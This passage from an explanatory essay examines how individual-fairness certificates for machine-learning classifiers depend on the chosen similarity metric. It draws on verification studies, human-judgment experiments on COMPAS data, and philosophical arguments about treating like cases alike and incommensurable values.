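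Khedr and Shoukry verify labels, so the chaining argument applies to their results. They test two fairness properties. Under the first, similar people differ only in a protected attribute. Under the second, they can also differ slightly in numerical features. Only the second creates chains, because the first doesn't allow numerical features to differ.

Khedr and Shoukry used the second property and a training method that penalises large score gaps between any two people. They certified every partition for a network trained on the Adult census data to predict income. People in the same partition share their categorical features. If the numerical features vary continuously, the chaining argument implies that they have no effect on the label within a partition. Two people who share a partition would then get the same prediction even if one worked 20 hours a week and the other 60.

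Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.55% to 82.34%, so the categorical features must contain most of the information the network needs. But someone who takes "100% certified" to mean that the network treats similar people consistently might not realise that it also ignores large differences in age and working hours.

Whole-number features, which Khedr and Shoukry's method allows, can break the chain. Suppose ages from 20 to 80 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that one year is about 0.017. A tolerance of 0.02 still links each age to the next. With a tolerance of 0.01, no two different ages are similar, and the network could treat every age differently. A feature with only five evenly spaced values, rescaled the same way, would break the chain at any tolerance below 0.25.

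If the tolerance is one year, the verdict can depend on whether people exactly one year apart count as similar. Khedr and Shoukry define similar people as those whose features differ by at most the tolerance, but their formula for counterexamples requires a difference strictly below it. When the tolerance is zero, as it is for most features under their first property, no pair can meet the strict condition, so a verifier built from that formula would pass every network. Their verifier does find violations under this property, so it presumably follows the definition.

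On the German credit data, Khedr and Shoukry raised the training weight on fairness in steps. The certified share rose from 8.64% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 74.33% to 66.33%. Benussi and colleagues report that about 70% of the people in this dataset belong to the more common class, so a classifier that gave everyone that label would have been more accurate than the fully certified network. A slightly lower weight gave 98.76% certification with 72.6% accuracy.

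Khedr and Shoukry recognise the danger. They warn that a classifier can get a high fairness percentage by giving nearly everyone the same label, and they report the share of positive decisions so that readers can check for this. Their results on a law school dataset, for the second property, show why the check is useful:

| Training method | Accuracy | Positive decisions | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
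| Ordinary | 87.60% | 21.51% | 6.87% |
| Penalty on gaps between any two people | 79.92% | 9.10% | 51.87% |
| Penalty near the training data only | 78.69% | 25.03% | 78.54% |

The first penalty raised the certified share by 45 points (the paper's text gives 55) and more than halved the number of positive decisions. A person who lost a positive decision might not consider this an improvement in fairness. Certification did not require this fall, though, because the second penalty led to more certified partitions and slightly more positive decisions. Khedr and Shoukry suggest that the network may have been too small to be both accurate and fair.

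Another of their experiments compares local and global checks on the Adult data:

| Tolerance for each numerical feature | Certified globally | Certified locally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.56% | 89.25% |
| 0.03 | 65.98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.40% | 81.42% |
| 0.07 | 57.39% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 66.35% | 99.95% |

Raising the tolerance only adds pairs that count as similar, so the certified share for one network can't rise. In Khedr and Shoukry's table, it rises from 6.56% to 65.98%, drops to 6.40% and rises again. One fixed network could not produce these figures if the verifier finished every check. Perhaps they trained a new network for each row, but they describe only one. They also write that the first four rows have 100% local certification, but only two of them do.

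The ordinary Adult network has a similar problem. Its certified share rises from 1.77% under the first property to 6.40% under the second, even though every pair that counts as similar under the first also counts under the second. These figures therefore can't show how tolerance affects fairness. Local certification is still far higher than global certification in every row of the table.

### What "27,739 times fairer" means

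Benussi and colleagues used three kinds of metric, two of which closely match the positions of the bank and the charity. One ignores the sensitive features and gives all the others the same tolerance, as the bank did. The other is a Mahalanobis distance learned from data. A program fits a model that predicts the sensitive feature from the remaining features, then sets the distance to zero along the directions the model uses. If tenure were the only feature that predicted an applicant's group, this metric would ignore tenure and count only income, as the charity wanted.

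Under both metrics, the certified bounds grew with ε and tended to shrink as Benussi and colleagues added layers. The third metric measures distance between the outputs of a separate ten-neuron network. It also gave usable bounds, although the Adult network was especially sensitive to changes in ε.

They compared training methods under the Mahalanobis metric only, with ε at 0.2. Their own method solves an optimisation problem for each training example to find the similar person whose score differs most. SenSR, an earlier method, also searches for such people but doesn't guarantee finding the worst case. For networks with more than one hidden layer, their method was better than SenSR by an average factor of 27,739, and better than removing the sensitive features by a factor of 78,598.

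These factors compare certified bounds on the score gap, so a network "27,739 times fairer" has a bound that many times smaller for pairs within 0.2 of each other under this metric. SenSR's developers designed it for this kind of distance, so the metric did not put it at a disadvantage. Benussi and colleagues found that their method still did much better at values of ε beyond 0.2. But the loan network's bound went from 0.10 to 0.46 when the metric changed, so the factor is no guide to how the two methods would compare under a different definition of similarity.

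Ratios also become very large when the smaller number is close to zero. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on the Adult data, the bounds were 0.0007 and 0.042, a factor of about 58. Both are below 0.15, so a bank with that tolerance would accept either one.

A classifier's scores can't differ by more than 1, so a factor of 27,739 requires a bound below 0.00004. By the chaining argument, ten steps of length 0.2 could then change the score by at most 0.0004, so the score would hardly respond to continuous features. It could still depend on categorical features, because individuals in different categories usually differ too much to count as similar. Benussi and colleagues report that balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, improved slightly, so the networks had not become constant.

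### Networks that pass and are still unfair

Fleisher describes two systems that treat similar people similarly under any metric and still seem unfair, so even a perfectly chosen metric would not remove every problem. In Universal Rejection, a program that advises a college on admissions recommends rejecting every applicant. In High Risk, a program that satisfies individual fairness scores people's risk of committing another crime. It still satisfies individual fairness after its creators raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason.

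Changing one number in the loan network reproduces both cases. If the bank replaces the −0.2 in its formula with −0.5, an applicant with 0.5 on both features drops from 0.3 to zero, and nobody's score rises. The worst gap between similar applicants remains 0.10, so the network still passes. If the bank uses −1 instead, everyone scores zero and the worst gap is zero, which is the best result a verifier can return.

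One reply is that these systems violate some other value, such as justice or goodness, rather than fairness. Fleisher gives several answers. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, so a system may not be able to violate one without violating the other. Many accounts of fairness also require that people can justify their treatment of others, and nobody could justify an arbitrary increase in risk scores. A rejected student who called the college unfair would seem to be using the word correctly. Finally, if fairness allowed such treatment, it would be a less useful goal for people who want to make machine learning more ethical.

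Räz accepts that Universal Rejection may be unfair to suitable applicants, but he points out that it need not be discrimination, which he defines as putting members of a social group at a relative disadvantage because of their membership. A certificate might still be useful evidence against discrimination, even if it can't establish fairness in Fleisher's wider sense. Räz also notes that rejecting everyone would seriously harm an institution that needs to accept people, so the case is unlikely in practice.

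Räz shows that a targeted manipulation can hurt one group more than another while preserving individual fairness. Suppose a bank has a network that satisfies individual fairness, and members of group A are overrepresented among people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The bank changes every score in that range to 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from every score above 0.5. No two people's scores move further apart, so any limit on score gaps that held before still holds.

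Suppose half of group A scores 0.5 and the other half 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.3 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.55. After the change, group A scores 0.4 and 0.5, averaging 0.45, while group B scores 0.3 and 0.7, averaging 0.50. The bank has created a gap between the groups' averages without violating the pairwise rule.

A second manipulation, which Räz calls folding, reverses the order of people within a range. The bank could leave a score of 0.4 unchanged and lower every score of 0.5 or above by 0.2. Again no gap between scores grows, but the applicant who had 0.5 now has 0.3 and ranks below the one who had 0.4. If most people in that range belong to group A, the bank prefers the weaker candidates from that group, and their later results could seem to justify further discrimination.

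Both manipulations work only if the groups have different distributions of scores, and both lower the scores of some people outside the target group, which the bank may not want. Räz adds that the first could happen without bad intent, for example when a developer normalises scores. An auditor who checked only the ranking would miss it, because it never reverses the order of two applicants. Comparing the groups' average scores would expose it, but the pairwise rule doesn't include that comparison, so the bank would have to add it to the specification.

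## Who supplies the similarity metric, and do people agree on it?

The bank and the housing charity disagreed about whether tenure should count, and the same network passed or failed depending on whose metric the verifier used. Someone, perhaps a regulator, a civil rights organisation or a domain expert, has to settle such disputes before a proof can start. Researchers have also tried fitting metrics to data and deriving them from the answers of people recruited online.

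### What the law provides

If a law defined similarity, the bank could copy the definition. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) cite their own review of US state and federal law, which found no statute or regulation that defines similarity or turns individual fairness into a concrete test. The review traces individual fairness to the way courts interpret the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. It covers only US law up to 2025, so it leaves open what newer US rules, the European Union's AI Act and the technical standards under that Act require.

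US constitutional law ranks personal attributes by how strong a justification a government needs for using them. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to classifications by race, while a classification by sex must be substantially related to an important government objective. Classifications by age face the most lenient test, "rational basis." Someone building a metric for a court's risk assessment tool could use this ranking as a guide to which differences to ignore, but they would still have to decide how many arrests make as large a difference as one conviction, and how far apart two people can be before they stop counting as similar. The ranking also doesn't cover features like tenure, which may carry information about a protected attribute.

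### Fitting a metric to data

Benussi and colleagues took their method for learning a Mahalanobis metric from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). The metric gives no weight to differences along the directions that a simple model uses to predict the sensitive attribute. Its weight matrix is S = I − P, where I is the identity matrix, which alone would give ordinary straight-line distance, and P picks out the part of a difference that lies along those directions.

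Suppose members of one group tend to have both lower incomes and shorter tenures, and the model predicts group membership from 0.6·income + 0.8·tenure. The fitted distance between two loan applicants is then

d = |0.8·(difference in income) − 0.6·(difference in tenure)|.

An applicant with an income of 0.25 and no tenure differs from an applicant with 1 on both features by 0.75 in income and 1 in tenure. The distance between them is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, so the metric treats them as identical. The loan network scores them 0 and 0.8, the lowest and highest scores it can give. To give equal scores to every pair at distance 0, a network would have to depend on the two features only through 0.8·income − 0.6·tenure, so if it rewarded income, it would have to penalise long tenure.

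This result follows from the assumption in the fitting that whatever predicts the sensitive attribute is irrelevant to the task. The charity had a reason to exclude tenure, because landlords had discriminated. The fitting uses only the correlation, so it would discount tenure just as much if the groups differed for some other reason. It would also discount income, which a lender has an obvious reason to consider.

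People still make several of the choices, including which attributes are sensitive, and the data must record those attributes. Benussi and colleagues chose sex and race for the Adult census data but only sex for their credit card data. The simple model can also miss indirect patterns, which then remain in the metric. The metric gives the same weight to every direction the model doesn't use, so the result depends on how someone scaled the features beforehand.

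Some methods that learn from data rely more directly on human judgment. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, as the first stage in training a fair model. Fleisher notes that the data for these methods can include human feedback and groups of examples that people hand-picked as similar.

### Asking a fair-minded judge

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) starts from the idea that people can recognise fairness without being able to describe it. Its method builds a metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", who never has to explain how they compare people. The arbiter answers questions about whether person a is more like b or c, and questions that ask for the distance between two people as a number. Ilvento assumes that people find it much harder to give these numbers consistently, so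 the method asks for as few as possible.

The method begins by choosing one person as a reference point, such as an existing customer of the bank. It uses the arbiter's answers to the easy questions to sort the other applicants by their distance from this customer, which takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 applicants. The arbiter then gives the distances for the first and last applicants in this order. If the two distances are within a chosen error α of each other, everyone in between is assigned the same distance. If not, the method splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. The number of hard questions grows much more slowly than the number of applicants.

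The method estimates the distance between any two applicants as the difference between their distances from the reference customer. If one is 0.3 away and the other 0.5, the estimate is 0.2. The real distance is at least 0.2, because going from the customer to the second applicant through the first can't be shorter than going directly, but it can be as large as 0.8. Two applicants who are both 0.3 from the customer get an estimate of zero, though they might be 0.6 apart. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

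Ilvento guarantees that no estimate exceeds the arbiter's true distance by more than α. Underestimates are safe because they only make the fairness rule stricter. If two people are 0.3 apart and the estimate is 0.2, the Lipschitz condition limits their score gap to 0.2, which is within the true limit of 0.3. Underestimates are also safe under the ε-δ rule, since they never remove a pair that should count as similar. But they can add pairs that the arbiter considers quite different, so a network might fail certification for treating those people differently.

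The guarantee is weaker for people the arbiter has never compared. For them, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn to tell whether someone is within a given distance of a reference person. Under that assumption, with high probability, the learned metric overestimates distance by more than a fixed error for only a small share of pairs. A verifier could still prove a claim about every pair that is similar under the learned metric, but the proof might not cover some pairs that the arbiter would have called similar.

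All of this is relative to the arbiter. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, answers honestly and knows the field. The arbiter's answers must also be consistent and stay the same throughout, and multiple arbiters must all agree. A relaxed version lets the arbiter give slightly inaccurate numbers and call some comparisons too close to judge. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use the easier type of question with a standard statistical model in which answers are partly random. They prove that their algorithm converges quickly to "the ground truth metric". This helps when arbiters sometimes make mistakes, but the proof requires one true metric behind the answers. If arbiters are evenly split on whether tenure matters, there may be no such metric.

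Ilvento doesn't expect arbiters to agree in practice, and would worry about any system in which they never disagreed. When they disagree strongly, she recommends discussion, which she hopes will be easier about specific cases than about abstract principles. Where society has no consensus about similarity, she suggests a fair procedure may be a better goal than a metric. She leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and policy, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of them.

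Arbiters may also need facts that the bank's data does not contain. In Ilvento's example, a college applicant took a year away from school. The reason could be illness or suspension, which are very different, and an arbiter who can't find out which it was can't make a meaningful comparison. A metric that uses only the recorded features would treat the two cases the same way.

### What researchers found when they asked people

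Most of the studies use data on COMPAS, a tool that helps US judges make bail decisions by scoring defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores and later criminal records of 7,214 people arrested in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed its attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants from the COMPAS data were to reoffend within two years and said whether each should get bail. The study then used three existing algorithms to look for a metric that puts defendants with similar risk ratings close together.

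The learned metrics were slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting the ratings of new defendants, and clearly better at telling which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's. Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison test with COMPAS's own scores in place of the human ratings. Depending on the settings, the learned metric got between 29% and 39% of the comparisons wrong, and straight-line distance got between 31% and 40% wrong. The difference is never more than five percentage points, though Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

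More seriously, nobody in the study judged similarity or fairness. Wang and colleagues assume that people's risk ratings encode their fairness metric. But participants saw each defendant's demographic details and earned an extra ten cents for every bail decision that matched whether the defendant reoffended, which encouraged them to use anything that seemed predictive. If a participant thought one group was more dangerous, the algorithm would have learned from their ratings to place that group further from everyone else.

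Participants gave very different bail answers even when they agreed about risk. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5% and others to none.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people about fairness directly rather than trying to build a metric. They showed 43 participants pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. For each pair, participants could say that the two should get the same treatment, that the first should do at least as well as the second, the reverse, or that there should be no constraint. The second and third options have no equivalent in a metric, because the distance from one person to another is the same in both directions.

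Jung and colleagues then train the most accurate classifier they can while limiting how far it violates these constraints. Suppose a quarter of the panel says that Alice should be at least as likely as Bob to get a loan, and the classifier gives Alice a 50% chance and Bob 80%. With an allowance of 10 points, the 30-point gap is a violation of 20 points. Because only a quarter of the panel asked for the constraint, the violation counts as 5 points towards an average that must stay below some limit. The method therefore doesn't require the panel to agree, or even each person to be consistent. But a limit on the average still allows large violations for some pairs, and the constraints cover only the pairs that people considered. A verifier like that of Benussi and colleagues needs a metric that covers every possible applicant.

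Jung and colleagues found that participants varied widely in what they considered fair and in how much their views conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of this conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, a more recent study, Shah (2026) separates the two numbers in the ε-δ rule by asking some people which defendants are similar and others how large a score gap they would accept. In the first part, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing anyone's race. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white ones. Shah then fitted a metric to the majority answer for each pair, so the metric doesn't record how close the votes were.

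In the second part, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged whether score gaps between similar defendants were acceptable. The typical Black respondent had a 50% chance of accepting a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. A network with a worst gap of 0.05 would pass by the white panel's standard and fail by the Black panel's. But the evidence that the panels differ is weak, because they judged different pairs of defendants and, on a stricter measure of tolerance, the interval for the difference (−0.035 to 0.075) includes zero. Tolerances varied more within each panel than between the panels, by a factor of five even among the middle half of respondents.

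The loan network's worst gap of 0.10 is above both of these typical tolerances, although people might accept larger gaps in loan scores than in scores that affect someone's freedom. It would be easy to meet the stricter standard without treating anyone better. Shah took a model that violated the tolerances for 22% of the tested pairs and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. The violations disappeared and the scores became less informative, but every score stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff, so no decision changed.

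### Should age, sex and race count?

Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether a metric for risk assessment should count age, sex and race. They selected 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two people in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a program trained by Nguyen and colleagues labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. The defendants also differed in age, sex and race in ten of the pairs and matched on all three in the other four.

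The 234 participants were US residents with a bachelor's degree who had passed the attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of four conditions. The control group saw only criminal history, which consisted of the class of the current charge, the type of offence, and the numbers of earlier arrests and convictions. Each of the other groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. Everyone judged the same 14 pairs and said whether the different labels were fair.

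| Information shown | Participants | Ratings | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 61 | 854 | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 57 | 798 | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 60 | 840 | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 56 | 784 | 54.2% |

None of the differences between conditions is statistically significant. The closest to significance is between the control and age groups (p = 0.06 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.38 after).

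The control group's figure may be the most important. In more than half of its ratings, participants called it fair to give opposite labels to people with similar records. In one pair, both defendants faced a violent non-felony charge and had 15 earlier arrests, and the main difference was that one had two convictions and the other had one. Participants may have thought a second conviction justified the high-risk label, or they may have trusted the program. They may also not accept that similar people should get the same label. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, matching defendants this way was a poor guide to which differences in labels people would call unfair.

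Nguyen and colleagues planned to treat a higher share of "fair" ratings as a reason to leave an attribute out, because they thought it would show that the attribute had made people less able to recognise unfair treatment of similar defendants. But it is at least as natural to treat the higher share as a reason to include the attribute. People who accept different labels after learning that one defendant is 20 and the other is 45 may consider age a relevant difference, which the metric ought to count.

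The experiment also can't rule out a sizeable effect. If every rating were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing age would run from about −0.3 to 9.2 percentage points. The real interval is probably wider, because each participant contributed 14 ratings. Nguyen and colleagues tried several other statistical models and again found no significant difference.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a metric should count age and sex but ignore race. The ratings can't support this distinction, because the result was the same for all three attributes. The researchers cite the lack of a significant effect as a reason to include sex, but they found no significant effect for race either.

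They also analysed the reasons that some participants wrote down. Only 13 comments mentioned race, and in 11 of those the participant called the labels unfair and gave race no role in the judgment. The same was true of 11 of the 21 comments that mentioned sex. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the different labels, often by arguing that a younger person could fairly get a higher risk score. This suggests that people are more willing to treat age as relevant than race or sex. But comments were optional, and the 13 on race come from a condition with 798 ratings. People who object to using race may also be more likely to mention it than people who were influenced by it.

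Answers to another question in the survey suggest a similar conclusion. When asked which features a risk assessment program should use, 91.5% of participants chose criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. However, the question was about the program's inputs, and a similarity metric can take into account an attribute that the program never receives.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish race from age and sex on legal and moral grounds. Courts scrutinize distinctions based on age and sex less strictly than those based on race. The paper adds that young people and men commit more violence on average, so a metric that counts age and sex would better reflect real differences in risk. It also notes that juvenile and adult courts can use different standards of proof, which makes criminal records hard to compare across ages. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that race correlates with some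 factors related to violence, but they cite research that attributes a link between race and violence to disadvantaged communities, and they argue that a metric shouldn't build in the effects of historical discrimination. They expect almost everyone to call it unfair if a program labeled a Black defendant high-risk and a white defendant low-risk when the two differed only in race.

These arguments are reasonable but open to dispute. Someone who thinks that social conditions explain much of the violence committed by men could use the argument about race to exclude sex from the metric as well. The choice matters in practice because a metric that counts sex could put men and women with identical records too far apart for a certificate to guarantee them similar treatment.

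### Why more judges don't remove a shared bias

Fleisher explains that a larger panel makes up for unreliable judges if each judge's errors are random, but that psychologists have found many errors that people make in the same direction without being aware of them.

Suppose the correct distance between a male and a female loan applicant is 0.05. Four judges who make only random errors might answer 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09. The errors cancel out, and the average is 0.05. If all four share a stereotype about women and money that adds 0.10 to each answer, they say 0.11, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.19, and the average is 0.15.

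If each judge's answer has a random error of typical size σ and a shared bias b, the average of n judges has a random error of about σ/√n and a bias of b. Averaging 100 judges cuts the random error to a tenth of a single judge's but leaves the bias unchanged, so the larger panel gives a more precise estimate that is still off by b. It may also look more trustworthy, since judges who share a bias tend to agree with each other.

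The bank counts applicants as similar when they are at most 0.1 apart, so the shared bias means the certificate doesn't cover this pair. Ilvento's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits only how far the metric can depart from the arbiter's answers.

Fleisher wrote that he knew of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in research on learning metrics, but Ilvento had discussed it in 2019. She suggests asking an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, the system can give the same comparison to other arbiters with the attribute removed or changed, and check whether their answers differ. Ilvento doesn't claim this solves the problem, and she thinks it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from what arbiters see. If the other arbiters can still guess that an applicant is a woman, their answers may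 be biased in the same way.

Fleisher compares the problem to one in moral philosophy, where people also have to rely on intuitions that may be biased. Philosophers usually test their intuitions about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. For machine learning, he proposes using a learned metric only together with other methods, such as group fairness checks, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate. For example, if the judges' stereotype led the bank to score many women too low, comparing men's and women's average scores or approval rates could reveal this even though every similar pair passed.

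Fleisher expects group checks to be less prone to implicit bias than learned metrics, though not immune. Group checks also give the bank less information than a counterexample does. A gap between the averages could come from a biased metric or from a real difference in the applicants' finances, and the check doesn't identify which pairs the judges got wrong. To find those pairs, someone would have to review individual comparisons and decide again who is similar to whom.

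## Can a moral judgment about similarity be written as a distance?

Even if the bank found unbiased judges who agreed about every case, "treat similar people similarly" might give the bank no guidance beyond the judges' own moral views. It is also unclear whether a distance, which gives every pair of people a single number, could represent those views.

### Is the rule empty?

The first doubt goes back to Aristotle. In *Politics*, he reports general agreement that equals ought to have equality, then asks, "equality or inequality of what?" In his example, the best flutes should go to the best players rather than to people from the best families, because good birth doesn't help anyone play.

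The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the idea of justice into a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for which cases are alike. Sinclair, who quotes Hart in an article on precedent, explains that courts need a criterion because any two cases differ in some respect, if only in when and where they happened, and also have something in common. The same is true of any two loan applicants. In Hart's terms, the ε-δ rule is the constant part and the metric is the varying part.

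Westen, an American law professor, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle means nothing until someone brings in outside values to determine which people and which treatments are alike, and that it is superfluous once those values are in place. Suppose a law entitles every adult citizen to vote, and an official turns away one of two eligible citizens. The official has broken the voting law, and saying that the official also treated equals unequally adds little. Westen thought talk of equality mostly caused confusion and recommended giving it up.

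His article provoked many replies. In 1997 Peters agreed that the traditional principle is a tautology, because it amounts to saying that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he distinguished it from a substantive principle, under which the way one person was treated is a reason to treat a similar person the same way.

Individual fairness resembles this second principle. The bank's metric determines who is similar but not what score anyone should get, so an applicant with 0.5 on both features could score 0.3 or 0.7. But if the bank gives that applicant 0.3, everyone within 0.1 of them must score between 0.15 and 0.45. Neither the metric alone nor any view about what each applicant deserves implies this limit, so Westen's argument doesn't make the pairwise rule superfluous, though it does show that the rule gets its moral content from the metric. Schauer's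 *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* similarly argues that without a substantive criterion of likeness, the maxim is a largely useless tautology.

A rule that accepts any criterion also accepts harmful ones. Gowder (2023) describes how critics such as Derrick Bell and Catharine MacKinnon worry that formal equality can protect a racial hierarchy. If the law may not take into account that one race dominates another, it can't counter that domination with measures like affirmative action, and the hierarchy survives.

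### Two admissions systems that both pass

Fleisher illustrates the emptiness objection with two university admissions programs. The first learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, even over equally qualified Black applicants. It predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second learned from decisions at a university that practises affirmative action. Staff there added points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation.

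Each program satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable metric. Suppose the first program scores a white applicant 0.8 and a Black applicant with the same record 0.6. It passes if the metric counts the difference in race as 0.2. For the second program, Fleisher describes a metric that treats a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. If the program gives both applicants 0.7, it passes too. A verifier could certify both programs with correct proofs.

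Fleisher thinks the second program is clearly better, even for someone who doubts that affirmative action is permissible. The Lipschitz condition doesn't explain the difference. To explain it, one has to judge when it is fair to count race, and do so before building the metric. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness without circularity.

Giving race no weight still takes a side in the dispute. Biswas and Rajan's basic specification requires the same class for two people who differ only in a protected attribute. If two applicants both have an SAT score of 1250 and the second university admits only the Black applicant, the specification would count this as a violation. Fleisher criticises methods of this kind because they make it impossible to count affirmative action as fair. Leaving out protected attributes also raises the question of what to do with features that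 correlate with them, such as tenure at the bank. The philosopher Eva (2024) raises this question in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, and also asks how much correlation is too much.

One reply, which Fleisher finds promising, is that a metric is still a useful way to collect moral judgments and apply them consistently. A metric also makes the judgments explicit. The first university may never have stated that race counts against Black applicants, but to get a certificate it would have to write down the 0.2, and then people could challenge it. Anyone who replies this way is defending individual fairness as a tool and no longer as a definition of fairness. The reply works only if a metric can represent the judgments.

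### Values without an exchange rate

Two values are incommensurable if no common measure applies to both, so nobody can trade one for the other at a fixed rate. In one of Fleisher's examples, Adele has finished her PhD and must choose between working for a charity and becoming a professor. She thinks both jobs are morally valuable and can't decide. Then a friend offers her $20 to take the professorship.

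If Adele had judged the two jobs exactly equal, the $20 should settle her choice. But it seems reasonable for her to stay undecided. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening, and it suggests that two options need not be equally good when neither is better. Ruth Chang argues that such options are related by "parity", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome argues that it is indeterminate how they compare. Fleisher's argument works on either view.

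He applies it to an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still can't decide.

Let Alice be the ideal applicant, so that a better applicant is closer to her, and let Claire⁺ be Claire with the higher score. Fleisher argues that a metric for this committee would have to satisfy

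d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire)
d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire⁺)
d(Alice, Claire⁺) < d(Alice, Claire).

The two equations imply that Claire and Claire⁺ are equally far from Alice, which contradicts the inequality, so no assignment of numbers can satisfy all three.

The conflict comes from the ordering of the real numbers. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if x is not larger than y, and y is not larger than z, then x is not larger than z. The committee's preferences lack this property, called negative transitivity. The committee doesn't prefer Claire⁺ to Bridget or Bridget to Claire, but it prefers Claire⁺ to Claire. Relaxing the other requirements on a metric wouldn't help, because the contradiction arises for any function that assigns real numbers to pairs of people.

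The argument is weaker than it looks, because the two equations assume that if the committee can't choose between two applicants, they must be equally far from the ideal. That would follow if the metric had to reproduce the committee's ranking, but a fairness metric only has to measure how different people are. Suppose the committee measures charity work, science and test results on separate scales and adds up the differences. Bridget is 1 below Alice in science, Claire is 1 below Alice in charity work, and both are 0.3 below Alice on the test. The retake reduces Claire's gap on the test to 0.28. The distances from Alice are 1.3 for Bridget, 1.3 for Claire and 1.28 for Claire⁺. These numbers are consistent, and the committee can use them while remaining undecided about whom to admit.

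But the committee's values don't determine these numbers. A unit of science could just as well count for 0.9 or 1.2 units of charity work, and each choice would change which score gaps the Lipschitz condition allows. So incommensurability makes part of the metric arbitrary, but it doesn't make a metric impossible, contrary to Fleisher's claim. A program that gives each applicant a single score has a similar problem even without a fairness requirement, because it has to place Bridget above, below or level with Claire.

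### Similarity without numbers

The ε-δ rule uses only whether a pair is within ε, so a yes-or-no relation would be enough in place of a full metric. John and colleagues' separate thresholds define such a relation without an exchange rate. For example, the committee could call two applicants similar if they have the same kind of achievements outside class and their SAT scores are within 50 points. Claire and Claire⁺ would then be similar, and Bridget would be similar to neither. The committee could also consistently decide that Bridget is similar to both. Sweetening causes no contradiction in either case because the relation doesn't rank anyone.

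One disadvantage is that a difference of 50 points is ignored while a difference of 51 rules out any comparison. Another is that the relation is symmetric, so the program could lower Claire's score slightly after her retake and still pass.

A partial order has a direction and can leave some pairs unranked, so it could place Claire⁺ above Claire and leave Bridget unranked against both. Fleisher suggests ranking people by similarity with a partial order, but objects that this would tie Bridget, Claire and Claire⁺. That would be true if the ranking had to treat unranked people as tied, but a partial order doesn't. He also objects, correctly, that an order doesn't represent the size of differences.

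On the loan network, a partial order could require that an applicant with at least as much income and tenure as another score at least as high. The network meets this requirement because both its weights are positive. But another network could also meet it while giving 0.2 to one applicant and 0.9 to someone with a slightly higher income. The bank could prevent this by combining the order with a yes-or-no relation and a tolerance. Some of the judgments that Jung and colleagues collected were that one defendant should do at least as well as another, and these would fit into such an order.

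Both structures therefore avoid the contradiction, but someone must still first make the moral judgments about which people are similar and who ranks above whom.

### Justified cutoffs

A distance can also forbid too much. An early version of *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* (Johnson 2018) called the like-cases maxim "either unhelpful or pernicious" as a theoretical principle. In the published version, Johnson and Jordan (2025) reject the claim that the maxim is empty. From a formal statement of it, they derive Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, neither of which could follow from a tautology. But they also find that the maxim decides far more cases than people would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

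The minimum driving age is one such case, according to Fleisher's account of their work. A person's chance of being eligible to drive is zero on the day before the relevant birthday and one on the birthday itself. The law can satisfy the Lipschitz condition only if the metric puts people on either side of the birthday at distance 1, the maximum.

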